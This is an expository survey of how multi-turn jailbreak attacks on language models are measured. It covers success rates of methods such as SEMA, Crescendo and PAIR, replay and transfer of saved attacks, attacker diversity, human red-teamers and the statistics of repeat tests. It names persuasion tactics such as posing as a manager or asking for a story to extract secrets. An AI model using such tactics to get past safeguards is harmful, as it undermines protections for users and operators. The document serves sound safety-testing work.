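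The table gives the average success rate across 159 HarmBench behaviours and five targets, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each behaviour has one conversation, scored either on the last reply or on any reply in the first ten turns.

| Attack | Reads replies | Last reply | Any reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | No | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| SEMA | No | 67.4% | 83.8% |
| Crescendo | Yes | 42.8% | 47.9% |
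| X-Teaming | Yes | 52.2% | 60.1% |
| TRACE | Yes | 67.9% | 72.1% |
| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 82.2% | 88.8% |

SEMA did better than Crescendo and X-Teaming without seeing any of the target's replies. When only the last reply counted, it matched TRACE, another trained attack, even though TRACE had the advantage of using the scoring judge to guide its attack. On AdvBench, where a different judge scored TRACE, it averaged 53.5% and SEMA averaged 74.5%.

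SEMA-Auto beat SEMA by about 15 percentage points when only the last reply was scored, but by 5 when a success on any reply counted. This suggests that much of the benefit of reading replies came from stopping at the right time, since SEMA always sends all seven messages, even when an earlier one has already worked. However, counting any reply favours longer conversations, and SEMA-Auto's were about half as long as SEMA's. Testers who use fixed scripts would do better to have the judge score every reply.

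SEMA-Auto kept a similar lead over SEMA on newer targets. The team trained the two attackers separately against each of four models. On HarmBench, SEMA-Auto succeeded more often than SEMA against GPT-5.4 (53.5% vs. 40.9%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (66.0% vs. 54.1%) and GPT-6 Astra (38.4% vs. 26.4%). Their training also differed, so reading replies may not explain the whole gap. TRACE also reads replies and was trained against each model, but it did worse than SEMA on all four.

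Crescendo, which had no special training, reached only 9.4% on GPT-5.4, 14.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.8% on GPT-6 Astra. SEMA did much better because its training had already used the target's replies. An attacker can learn about a target before the test, and the plan it then writes differs greatly from a script by someone who has never seen the target.

### When the target remembers too

In Security Arena's normal set-up, only the attacker remembers earlier attempts. This matches a product whose users can open a new chat after each refusal, but not a single long conversation, in which the target can also see the failed attempts.

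As the first section described, the attack succeeded less often when the target had this memory. But the attacker's instructions still described every attempt as a new session, so Jain and colleagues also tried instructions written for a continuing conversation:

| Attacker's instructions | Target starts afresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt is a new session | 31 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
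| The conversation continues | 2 of 54 | 8 of 54 |

The instructions mattered even more than the target's memory. Against a target without memory, the wrong instructions reduced the number of successes from 31 to two. When the instructions matched the set-up, the success rate was 57.4% without memory and 14.8% with it, but part of that difference comes from the instructions.

Nearly all of the effect of memory came from one scenario. With the original instructions, memory cut successes in the meeting scenario from 13 in 18 to one in 18, but in the password scenario only from 13 to 11. In a third scenario, where the attacker tries to get a weak conference paper accepted, there were five successes with or without memory. Opus was the only attacker. Memory can protect a target in some tasks, but three scenarios are too few to estimate how much it helps in general.

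### Replaying an attack on the same model

Even if reading the target's replies helps an adaptive attacker find a failure, the messages it found might still work when a tester saves them and resends them as a fixed script. In this method, called frozen replay, the target writes new replies but the attacker's messages stay the same.

Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful battles three times on each of the three targets, for a total of 558 trials. They sent the saved messages in their original order, each in a new session, until one succeeded or none were left. The saved battles included the attacker's failed attempts, and any message could succeed in the replay.

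The replay succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) on the model that the attacker had originally beaten, with a 95% confidence interval of 58.1% to 75.8%. The rate was 73.7% on Gemini, 69.4% on GPT-5.4 and 44.4% on Opus, but the Opus figure comes from only 12 saved battles and could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 67%.

About a third of the replays failed although the messages and the target were nominally the same. One reason is that the team collected messages that had worked once, so a message that works half the time could be included and then fail in about half of its replays. Companies can also change a model without changing its name. The team didn't save the targets' replies from this experiment, so nobody can check the failures or apply another scoring rule.

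Companies often use saved attacks as regression tests, which check whether a known fault is still present in a new version. Suppose the shop has 30 saved attacks, each of which once obtained a forbidden item from its assistant. The shop updates the assistant, replays each attack once, and finds that 12 still work. If two thirds of such attacks succeed on any given replay, only about 20 would have worked on the old version, so the better estimate of the improvement is from 20 to 12 rather than from 30 to 12. The shop should therefore replay every attack several times on both versions.

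A replay is still a good way to check whether a known failure remains, because the tester doesn't have to search for it again. Attacks in new live battles in Security Arena succeeded only 11.4% of the time on average, and a successful one might have exposed a different failure from the one the developers had tried to fix. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one for replays, because the saved battles come from scenarios where an attack had already worked.

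### How much of the conversation the replay needs

Security Arena's replays are separate messages. In a multi-turn conversation, each message may depend on the ones before it, so a tester also needs to know how much of the conversation to keep. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) measured this by removing messages from the beginning.

Let $v_j$ be the judge's score at turn $j$ of the original conversation. The team sends only the last $k$ user messages in a new conversation, unchanged, and the target writes new replies. Let $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ be the score that this shorter version reaches. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original score, apart from a small permitted loss $\epsilon$:

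$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{\,k : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\,\}$$

Dividing the effective horizon by $j$ gives the share of the conversation that was enough. For example, suppose a tester obtained the shop's staff code with five messages. Sending only the last one or two doesn't produce the code, but sending the last three does. The effective horizon is 3, and the share is 60%.

Wei and colleagues applied this to two attacks, with up to five turns per conversation. X-Teaming attacked Llama 3.3 70B, and TROJail, which uses a trained attacker, attacked Llama 3.1 8B. In successful conversations with three or more turns, the average share was about 50% to 60%. A larger run with X-Teaming produced 111 successful five-turn conversations, with an average share of 51%. Among two-turn conversations, the average was 73% for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail. With two turns, the share can only be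 100% or 50%, and 50% means the last message alone was enough. This was therefore the case in about 54% of the two-turn conversations for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail.

The messages that could be left out of the replay may still have been necessary for finding the attack. The attacker wrote its later messages after reading the replies to the earlier ones, and it might not have thought of them without those replies. Wei and colleagues themselves distinguish between what is needed to find an attack and what is needed to replay it. This distinction explains how replies can be very useful during the search even though a saved attack can work without most of the exchange that led to it.

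*M2S* takes conversations in which people had broken a model's safeguards and rewrites each as a single prompt. These prompts succeeded up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations. However, rewriting changes a conversation more than replaying it does, because the new prompt can draw on everything that was said.

The average of about half is a rough figure. The measure takes the first length that works, but a target's replies vary by chance, so a short version can succeed or fail through luck. If every shortened version of a five-turn attack had the same 25% chance of success and the team tried each length once, the average share would still be about 49%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. The average also covers only attacks that work when the tester replays the whole conversation, because the others have no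 effective horizon.

Some conversations also depend on their opening turns. In the swear-word example from the first section, Russinovich and colleagues found that the third message usually failed when they left out the first. The last message in that example referred to the model's previous answer. X-Teaming and TROJail may rely less on such references, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

A tester could use the measure to make regression tests shorter and cheaper. A shorter script also has fewer messages that might not fit the target's new replies. But the shortened version is only known to work on the old model. If it fails on the new one, the tester should try the full conversation before concluding that the fault is gone.

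### What a passed regression test leaves open

A new version can resist every saved attack and still be vulnerable to slightly different ones. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested several versions of the same model, both with fixed templates and with their adaptive attacker. These are average success rates over three runs:

| Version of the model | Fixed templates | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
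| Before safety training | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Trained on fixed templates, first method | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Trained on fixed templates, second method | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| Trained on adaptive attacks, then on examples of safe behaviour | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With the second method, the training more than halved the fixed templates' success rate but hardly changed the adaptive attacker's. A company that used only the templates as its regression test would have greatly overestimated the improvement. The fixed tests covered 168 cases and the adaptive ones 1,187, so the two columns aren't directly comparable, but the changes within each column are more reliable.

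The two kinds of test can also agree, as they do in the last row. This model had learned from the replies that adaptive attackers provoked in training, and it resisted both fixed scripts and adaptive attackers. The team used related attackers for training and testing, which may have helped the model. When a different attacker, GPT-5.4, was used on tasks from another benchmark, the attack success rate was 14.1%.

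In an older example, Chao and colleagues found prompts with PAIR on undefended models, then sent the same prompts to models protected by SmoothLLM, a defence that tests randomly altered copies of each prompt. The success rate fell from 51% to 10% on GPT-3.5 and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. This shows that the defence stops many existing attacks. But PAIR could not adapt its prompts to the defence, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection would remain if it could.

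### Replaying an attack on a different model

Saved attacks lose much more when a tester sends them to another model. In Security Arena, only 44 of 372 such replays succeeded, or 11.8%, compared with 67.2% on the original target. The average conceals large differences between pairs of models:

| Attack originally found on | Replayed on Opus | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
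| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini about as often as on GPT-5.4, but attacks found on Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. Gemini seems to share many of GPT-5.4's weaknesses and to have others of its own. In the main battles, 24 of Gemini's 53 failures came from three scenarios in which Opus never failed, so saved attacks from those scenarios probably had little chance against Opus, however the attacker had worded them. The figures for attacks found on Opus and GPT-5.4 come from 12 saved battles each, so the exact percentages could easily change with a new sample.

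To test whether Crescendo attacks transfer between models, Russinovich and colleagues took all the user's messages from successful attacks on other models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Some messages referred to text that only the original model had written, so the researchers regard the results as a lower bound on how well the attacks could transfer.

Most of the 15 tasks transferred to some extent, but success rates varied widely. A political misinformation task succeeded at least 90% of the time on both models. An extremist manifesto and a sexually explicit scene almost never succeeded, although the live attack had obtained both from each model at least once. The misinformation task was also easy for the live attack, which needed only one or two turns on every model. The explicit scene took at least four turns, but the manifesto sometimes took only two or three, so conversation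 length doesn't fully explain which attacks transfer.

PAIR's attacks are single prompts, which can't refer to an earlier reply. Chao and colleagues saved the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 or Vicuna and tried them on the other models. The table compares the results with those of live PAIR searches. The live column gives success rates over all 100 behaviours, and the other two give success rates over the saved prompts.

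| Target | Live PAIR search | Prompts saved from GPT-4 | Prompts saved from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 71% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Saved prompts worked nearly as well as a new search against GPT-3.5, but much less well against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. PAIR had found prompts that broke Vicuna on 88 behaviours, and 52% of them, about 46, also worked on GPT-3.5. A live search against GPT-3.5, with up to 90 prompts for each behaviour, succeeded on 51. On GPT-4, the saved prompts succeeded on about 24 behaviours, compared with 48 for a live search. On Gemini Pro, they succeeded on about 22, compared with 73.

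The choice of test also changed how the models ranked. In the live searches, Gemini Pro was the most vulnerable of the three newer commercial models that PAIR could often break. With the prompts saved from Vicuna, it was the least vulnerable of the three, though only slightly less vulnerable than GPT-4. All of these models are now obsolete, but the same problem applies to any comparison that relies on attacks found on one model.

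### Saved attacks as a comparison between models

All three transfer experiments show that a saved attack is partly specific to the model on which the attacker found it. A collection of such attacks is therefore a harder test for the original target than for models that differ from it.

If a tester used the 62 saved battles from Security Arena as a benchmark, attacks would succeed 60.8% of the time against Gemini, 19.4% against GPT-5.4 and 10.8% against Opus. In the live battles, the rates were 16.8%, 9.5% and 7.9%. The order is the same, but Gemini looks nearly six times as vulnerable as Opus in the saved battles, rather than about twice. Much of the difference arises because 38 of the 62 saved battles came from attacks on Gemini.

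Leaving out the attacks found on the model under test doesn't solve the problem, because each model is then tested on a different set of attacks. Gemini's set consists only of attacks that had succeeded against one of the two stronger models. The resulting rates are 40.3% for Gemini, 7.3% for GPT-5.4 and 2.7% for Opus, which makes Gemini look about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus.

A tester can reduce this bias by finding all the attacks on several models that are not part of the comparison. MultiBreak and Jailbreak Distillation do this by keeping attacks that work on a group of open models. A target that closely resembles one of those models may still be at a disadvantage. Selecting attacks this way also favours those that transfer easily. If Crescendo's results are typical, such a collection will contain many of the easier behaviours and few of the harder ones, which an attacker may be able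 to obtain only by responding to the particular target.

A high score for a saved collection of attacks is good evidence that the target has the weaknesses they exploit. A low score is harder to interpret when the attacks were developed against other models, because the target may just have different weaknesses. To find out, the tester needs to run at least some live attacks on each model, with the same attacker and budget.

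## How much of the range of attacks each method covers

Even a tester who runs live attacks on every model tries only some of the attacks that real users might, and the success rate doesn't show which ones are missing. A test can leave out harmful behaviours, persuasion tactics, conversation paths or types of adversary. In the shop, full coverage would mean the following:

| Kind of coverage | What a complete test of the shop's assistant would include |
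|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | Everything that the assistant must not reveal |
| Persuasion tactics | Every way of asking, such as claiming to be a manager or asking for a story |
| Conversation paths | Every course the conversation could take, depending on the assistant's replies |
| Types of adversary | Everyone who might try, from a curious customer to a professional fraudster |

Fixed scripts can guarantee coverage of chosen behaviours and tactics because their makers decide on both in advance. SafeDialBench, for example, starts from six areas of harm and seven attack methods. A reviewer can count the scripts for each combination and ask for more where there are too few. But the guarantee applies only to what the scripts attempt. If the target refuses the first message, the script may never properly test a tactic planned for the third.

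Scripts cover far fewer conversation paths. Suppose an attacker sorts the target's replies into $b$ kinds and has a different next message for each. Over $T$ turns, the number of possible message sequences is:

$$b^{\,T-1}$$

With three kinds of reply (a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal) and five turns, there are 81 possible sequences, and a script contains one of them. An adaptive attacker also follows only one sequence per conversation, but the target's replies help determine which one, and later attempts can follow others. If the tester supplies a list of behaviours, the attacker will try them all. However, it usually chooses its own tactics, so the tester can't be sure that it will ever use a particular one, such as claiming to be a manager.

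Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, tested an extreme case of an attack that ignores the model's replies. They put 100 harmful questions to four models from 2023 and answered every reply with the same complaint. The highest harm score in each conversation averaged 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, barely above the 1.07 for asking each question once. Four methods in which a model wrote the attacks averaged between 1.52 and 2.07.

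The tester's rules determine who the attacker resembles, so neither scripts nor adaptive attackers automatically cover different types of adversary. For example, the training set-up in *GPT-Red* (2026) rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. This makes the attacker more like an ordinary user but leaves out people who paste in strange strings of characters.

### Why an adaptive search can be narrow

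Most adaptive attacks stop at the first success. This is efficient if the tester only wants a success rate, but it misses other ways of obtaining the same behaviour. If the shop's assistant gives the code to someone who claims to be a manager, the search ends before the tester learns that a request for a story would also have worked. The shop may then fix only the first weakness.

Attackers that learn from their results also tend to return to tactics that work. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this by training a small open model to attack another, rewarding it only for success. After each update, the attacker wrote eight single-message attacks for each of 26 behaviours. Tava converted the messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. If $d_b$ is the average distance between the attacks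 on behaviour $b$, the share of the original variety that remains is:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}$$

In three separate runs, the attacker lost 37–39% of its variety, while its success rate on the first attempt rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. By the end, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded on every behaviour (an ASR@8 of 100%), so a tester who looked only at ASR@8 could not have told that the attacks had become more alike.

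The mix of tactics changed too. Fictional and hypothetical framing grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end, although four tactics still had substantial shares in one run. The attacks also became longer, which may explain part of the loss of variety, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the loss to between 28% and 32%. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may also have exaggerated the effect.

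Rewarding an attacker for variety doesn't necessarily widen the range of attacks it covers. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers trained for prompt injection could earn such rewards by rewording a few strategies. Their coverage of attacks they had not seen stopped improving during training.

#### What the attacker model refuses to write

An attacker model can use only the tactics it can generate and does not refuse to write. Most of the chat models that *ATTCK-R* (2026) tried as attackers refused the role. With Llama 3.3 70B, some conversations continued for many turns without a real attack. Only models from the Qwen 3 family were practical for the full experiment, so the results depend on the tactics those models can generate.

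The choice of attacker also mattered in the older experiment by Kour and colleagues. Against Mixtral, the average harm score ranged from 1.64 when Llama 2 13B was the attacker to 2.64 when Mixtral attacked itself. The models that were easier to attack also tended to be better attackers. This fits Chao and colleagues' suggestion that safety training makes a model a worse attacker, but four models are too few to establish it.

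### How researchers measure variety

Embedding scores can be misleading when they compare attacks on different behaviours. Song and colleagues tested this in *CoFiBreak* with prompts for 50 behaviours. On a scale where 1 means identical, prompts with the same behaviour and tactic had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the tactic lowered the average to 0.65, while changing the behaviour lowered it to 0.35. A raw score for a whole test therefore mostly reflects which behaviours the test includes. Tava avoided this problem by comparing only attacks on the same behaviour.

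Song and colleagues instead removed the information about the behaviour from the embeddings before comparing them. The table shows the remaining variety on HarmBench (a higher score means more varied attacks) and the success rates for ten conversations per behaviour. The team trained their own attacker, also called CoFiBreak, for both success and variety.

| Attack | Variety | ASR@10 on Llama 3.1 8B | ASR@10 on Claude Opus 4.6 |
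|---|---|---|---|
| TROJail | 0.366 | 80.5% | 15.1% |
| CoFiBreak | 0.363 | 98.1% | 52.8% |
| Crescendo | 0.316 | 74.2% | 40.9% |
| ActorAttack | 0.302 | 20.8% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | 0.289 | 79.2% | 20.1% |
| SEMA | 0.197 | 98.1% | 24.5% |

SEMA had the least varied attacks but tied for the highest success rate on Llama, while ActorAttack's attacks were more varied and rarely succeeded. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that an attack covers many tactics. CoFiBreak writes all its messages before the conversation starts, yet its attacks were more varied than those of Crescendo, which reads every reply. A set of scripts can cover many tactics even though each script follows a single path.

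The variety score favours CoFiBreak because its training rewarded something very similar. As a separate check, the team counted how many of 397 detailed tactics appeared in each attacker's successful attacks. An attacker with more successes will usually show more tactics, so the team compared equal numbers of successes. CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tactics as SEMA, depending on the target.

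*OpenRT* (2026) used another variety score and found that attacks written by a model varied far more than attacks based on templates. X-Teaming scored 0.795, PAIR 0.787 and Crescendo 0.766, while CodeAttack's templates scored 0.108. X-Teaming ranked above Crescendo here but below it in *CoFiBreak*, so small differences in variety depend on the measure. The number of named strategies isn't a reliable measure of variety either, since Zhang and colleagues found that repeating Crescendo's one strategy produced conversations about as varied as X-Teaming's.

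Variety and success were also only loosely related in *OpenRT*. The Mousetrap attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on GPT-5.2 with a variety score of 0.174, while the more varied TreeAttack succeeded 11.0% of the time. A repetitive attack may be enough to show that a target can fail, but testers need more varied attacks to learn how many different ways it can fail.

### What a second and third attacker add

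One way to widen a search is to use several attacker models. In Security Arena, Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs against each target as the best single attacker. But the three also had three times as many battles, 315 per target instead of 105.

This comparison is weak evidence about the range of attacks. Two inputs in the same scenario counted as distinct if their text differed at all, and all the successful ones did differ, so the combined totals equal the number of battles the attackers won. If the best attacker had fought three times as many battles at the same success rate, it would probably have found more distinct inputs than the three did together.

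The number of scenarios in which the target failed at least once is a better measure. The full results give these counts, out of 21 scenarios:

| Target | Distinct inputs, best attacker | Distinct inputs, all three | Scenarios, best attacker | Scenarios, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 9 | 12 |

The additional attackers revealed no new failing scenarios for Opus, one for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. These gains are uncertain, because each attacker had only five battles per scenario and target. For example, Opus as the attacker never persuaded Gemini to give away an item in a game shop, while GPT-5.4 succeeded all five times. In a later experiment, however, Opus succeeded in 10 of 15 battles.

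The evidence is stronger for one gap in an attacker's abilities. In a repeat of the scenario with the weak conference paper, GPT-5.4 failed in all 20 of its attacks on Gemini, while Opus succeeded in 11 of 20 and Gemini itself in 15 of 20. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have missed a serious weakness.

#### Two scenarios with opposite rankings

The paper scenario and the password scenario rank the same models in opposite ways. Jain and colleagues noticed this in the main experiment and repeated both scenarios with 60 new battles per target:

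| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the password | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Accepts the weak paper | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Across both scenarios, attacks succeeded 25% of the time on Opus and 24% on Gemini. Despite these similar averages, a company handling passwords and a conference handling papers should draw very different conclusions from the results.

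The weaknesses also needed different remedies. The team added a paragraph telling the targets to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. In a separate set of battles against the three models, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none in the paper scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

### People as attackers

Before capable automated multi-turn attacks were widely available, it was mainly people who explored many conversation paths. For the 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues, experienced testers at the company Scale AI attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three testers worked separately on each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, each spending up to 30 minutes. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

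The team compared these results with six automated attacks that used single messages. The last column counts a behaviour if any of the six obtained it.

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | All six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, people had success rates above 70% against defences that kept automated attacks to single-digit rates. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but people reached only 51.7% against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. CYGNET's figures for automated attacks also come from its developers' own tests, which used a different set-up.

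The gap between the human and automated attacks doesn't directly measure human skill, because the people could hold a conversation and the programs couldn't. More than 91% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench behaviours used more than one turn. The team left out Crescendo because its code was not yet public. The human attacks also cost far more, and neither side's budget could be converted into the other's.

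Li, Han and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, after removing sensitive material. Testers had labelled each success with its main tactic, and the mix of tactics varied between defences. Direct requests made up 53% of the successes against DERTA but only 14% against LAT. These shares are rough because each success got only one label, even if it combined several tactics.

#### What later programs have matched

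Automated attackers have since matched or exceeded the human success rate on at least one of these defences, circuit breakers. In separate tests, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran multi-turn attacks that did about as well as people had, and Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that did much better.

Programs can match people's success rate without matching the range of their attacks. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues organised, people broke scenarios that the automated search could not. The team warns that the two success rates are hard to compare, because competitors ranged from experts to beginners who submitted the same thing repeatedly, while a program can make many more attempts than a person. Jain and colleagues add that people can pursue strategies that attacker models have learned to refuse.

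Human testers also leave gaps in coverage. The testers in the 2024 study were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and only a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. Li, Han and colleagues also asked them to recover hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had been trained to remove it. They succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, twice the rate of the six automated attacks combined, but found the task too difficult to do in the usual 30 minutes. The test may therefore have underestimated what a trained biologist could obtain.

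### Which tactics work on which model

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained attackers to choose from 40 persuasion techniques and state their choice before writing each message. They trained a separate attacker for each of four small open models, then recorded how often each technique led to a harmful reply when the attacker used it.

Storytelling worked against Qwen 2.5 7B on 63% of the turns in which the attacker tried it, compared with 47% against Gemma 2 9B and 38% against Llama 3.1 8B. Logical arguments worked more often than stories against Llama, at 53%. Presenting evidence worked 34% of the time against Qwen but 10% against Llama. Tactics based on commitments and relationships produced 7.8% of the successes against Mistral 7B and at most 2.5% against any other model.

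To measure how widely successes were spread over the tactics, the team used entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of successful conversations in which tactic $c$ produced the first harmful reply, then:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Entropy is 0 if one tactic produces every success, 1 if two tactics share them equally and 2 if four do. It ranged from 1.08 for Gemma, equivalent to about two equally successful tactics, to 1.78 for Mistral, equivalent to about three and a half. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against Llama (81.0%) and Gemma (80.5%), but those that succeeded against Gemma relied on a narrower set of tactics.

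These figures depend on the attackers as well as the targets. The attackers used only 27 of the 40 techniques, which Feng, Wu and colleagues attribute to the attackers' learned preferences, and the other 13 might have worked. Success rates for individual tactics can also mislead, because tactics used later in a conversation are tried on requests that earlier tactics failed to get answered. A fairer test would assign tactics at random at the same point in similar conversations.

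The labels seem fairly reliable, since two judge models agreed that 85.7% of the messages they checked used the stated technique. But most successes came on the first turn, so the experiment shows more about opening tactics than about the different ways a conversation can develop.

### Equal success rates with different gaps

A grid of behaviours and tactics can show differences that a single success rate hides. Suppose the tester tries four tactics on two versions of the shop's assistant, A and B, for each of four things they must not reveal. Each cell shows which version failed:

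| | Direct question | Claim to be a manager | Request for a story | Request for a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff discount code** | A | A and B | A | A |
| **Supplier prices** | – | B | – | – |
| **Another customer's order** | – | B | – | – |
| **Unannounced sales** | – | B | – | – |

Each version failed in 4 of 16 trials, so both have an ASR of 25%. Version A protects everything except the staff code, which it reveals no matter how the tester asks. A filter that blocks the code in replies might be enough to fix it. Version B reveals everything to anyone who claims to be a manager, so it needs a way to check who is asking.

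If the tester counted behaviours instead of trials, A would still score 25% but B would score 100%. An adaptive attacker that tended to use stories would find A's leak but none of B's.

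## Whether a result can be repeated and trusted

Repeating a test can mean sending the same inputs, getting the same conversation or reaching the same conclusion. In the shop example, the same inputs would be the same four questions, word for word. The same conversation would also include the same answers from the assistant. Two testers could have different conversations and still reach the same conclusion, such as that the assistant reveals the staff code to anyone who claims to be a manager.

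Rerunning a fixed script guarantees the same inputs but not the same replies, because the target writes new ones each time. With an adaptive attacker, the inputs can change too, since one different reply can alter every later message. A tester using either method can still check whether a repeat test supports the same conclusion, which is usually what matters for a safety decision.

### Same messages, different replies

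Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label varied across the 20 runs. Even in the five runs at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, the label varied for 5% to 12% of requests. Small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic probably caused some of these changes, and inconsistent judging caused others.

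Conversations may vary more than single replies. Song and colleagues ran a sample of the MultiBreak scripts at temperature 0 against Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Larsen's study. The scripts succeeded 58.8% of the time on one attempt and 89.9% within ten. The two figures would have been equal if the replies and verdicts had been the same every time. A small change in an early reply can grow because every later reply builds on it. The scripts had also been selected because they worked on several open models, so many may bring the target close to the line between refusing and complying.

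For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run gave the same label as a larger sample 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The MultiBreak result suggests that conversations need more runs than this.

Testers can avoid unannounced changes to hosted models by keeping their own copy of an open model. This is one reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, used only open models as targets.

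### Repeating the conclusion of an adaptive test

To repeat an adaptive test, a second tester needs the attacker's exact version, instructions, sampling settings and budget. The original transcripts also help, because the tester can compare them with the new ones to see whether the attacker behaves as it did before.

Jain and colleagues ran Security Arena's password and paper scenarios three times, once with a few battles and twice with more. These are the successes with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker:

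| Scenario and target | First test | Second test | July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 13 of 20 | 38 of 60 |
| Password, GPT-5.4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 20 | 14 of 60 |
| Password, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1 of 20 | 12 of 60 |
| Weak paper, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 |
| Weak paper, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 60 |
| Weak paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 5 | 11 of 20 | 47 of 60 |

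Opus's weakness in the password scenario and Gemini's in the paper scenario appeared in every test, but the failure rates were less stable. Between the second and third tests, Gemini's rate rose from 5% to 20% with the password and from 55% to 78% with the paper. The increases could be due to chance or a change in the model, and the team can't tell which because its records don't include the model revision used for part of the July test.

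The team chose these scenarios because the first test had shown large differences between the targets. Differences picked because they are large are often partly due to luck, so the later battles are better evidence than the first ones.

### What varies in each method

Fixed scripts remove some sources of variation but leave others:

| Source of variation | Effect with a fixed script | Effect with an adaptive attacker | What to report |
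|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the target's replies | Changes replies and verdicts | Also changes the attacker's later messages | Several runs per behaviour |
| Updates to the target | Change the results | Change the results | Model version and test dates |
| Chance in the attacker's messages | None | Produces a different attack each time | Several complete runs of the search |
| Updates to the attacker | None | May make it stronger, weaker or more likely to refuse | Version, instructions and settings |
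| Choice of behaviours | Changes the score | Changes the score | Intervals that group results by behaviour |
| Judge errors | Change the score | Change the score and the search | Error rates for each target and attack |

Grouping by behaviour matters because attempts at the same behaviour tend to end the same way. Suppose a tester picks 20 of the hundreds of things that a larger shop's assistant must not reveal, makes ten attempts at each, and succeeds in 50 of the 200 attempts. If the attempts were all independent, the 95% interval around the 25% success rate would run from about 19% to 31%.

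Let $\rho$ measure how alike the results for one behaviour are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then $m$ attempts at each of $n$ behaviours are worth about this many independent attempts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 200 attempts give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 11% to 39%. Even a thousand attempts at each of the 20 items would give no more information than 40 independent ones. The tester needs to try more items to learn more about the rest of the list.

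Testers can calculate such an interval by repeatedly drawing behaviours at random from their results, along with all the attempts at each one, and measuring how much the success rate varies. Jain and colleagues similarly grouped their replay results by saved attack and got an interval of 58.1% to 75.8%. Treating the 186 trials as independent would have given a narrower interval of about 60% to 74%.

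#### What zero successes prove

A test with no successes still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. Jain and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. When none of $n$ independent trials succeeds, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

With no successes in five trials, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 43%. With none in 60, it could still be about 6%. Opus's first five battles in the paper scenario were therefore very weak evidence, but the 60 in July are good evidence that this attack rarely works on Opus.

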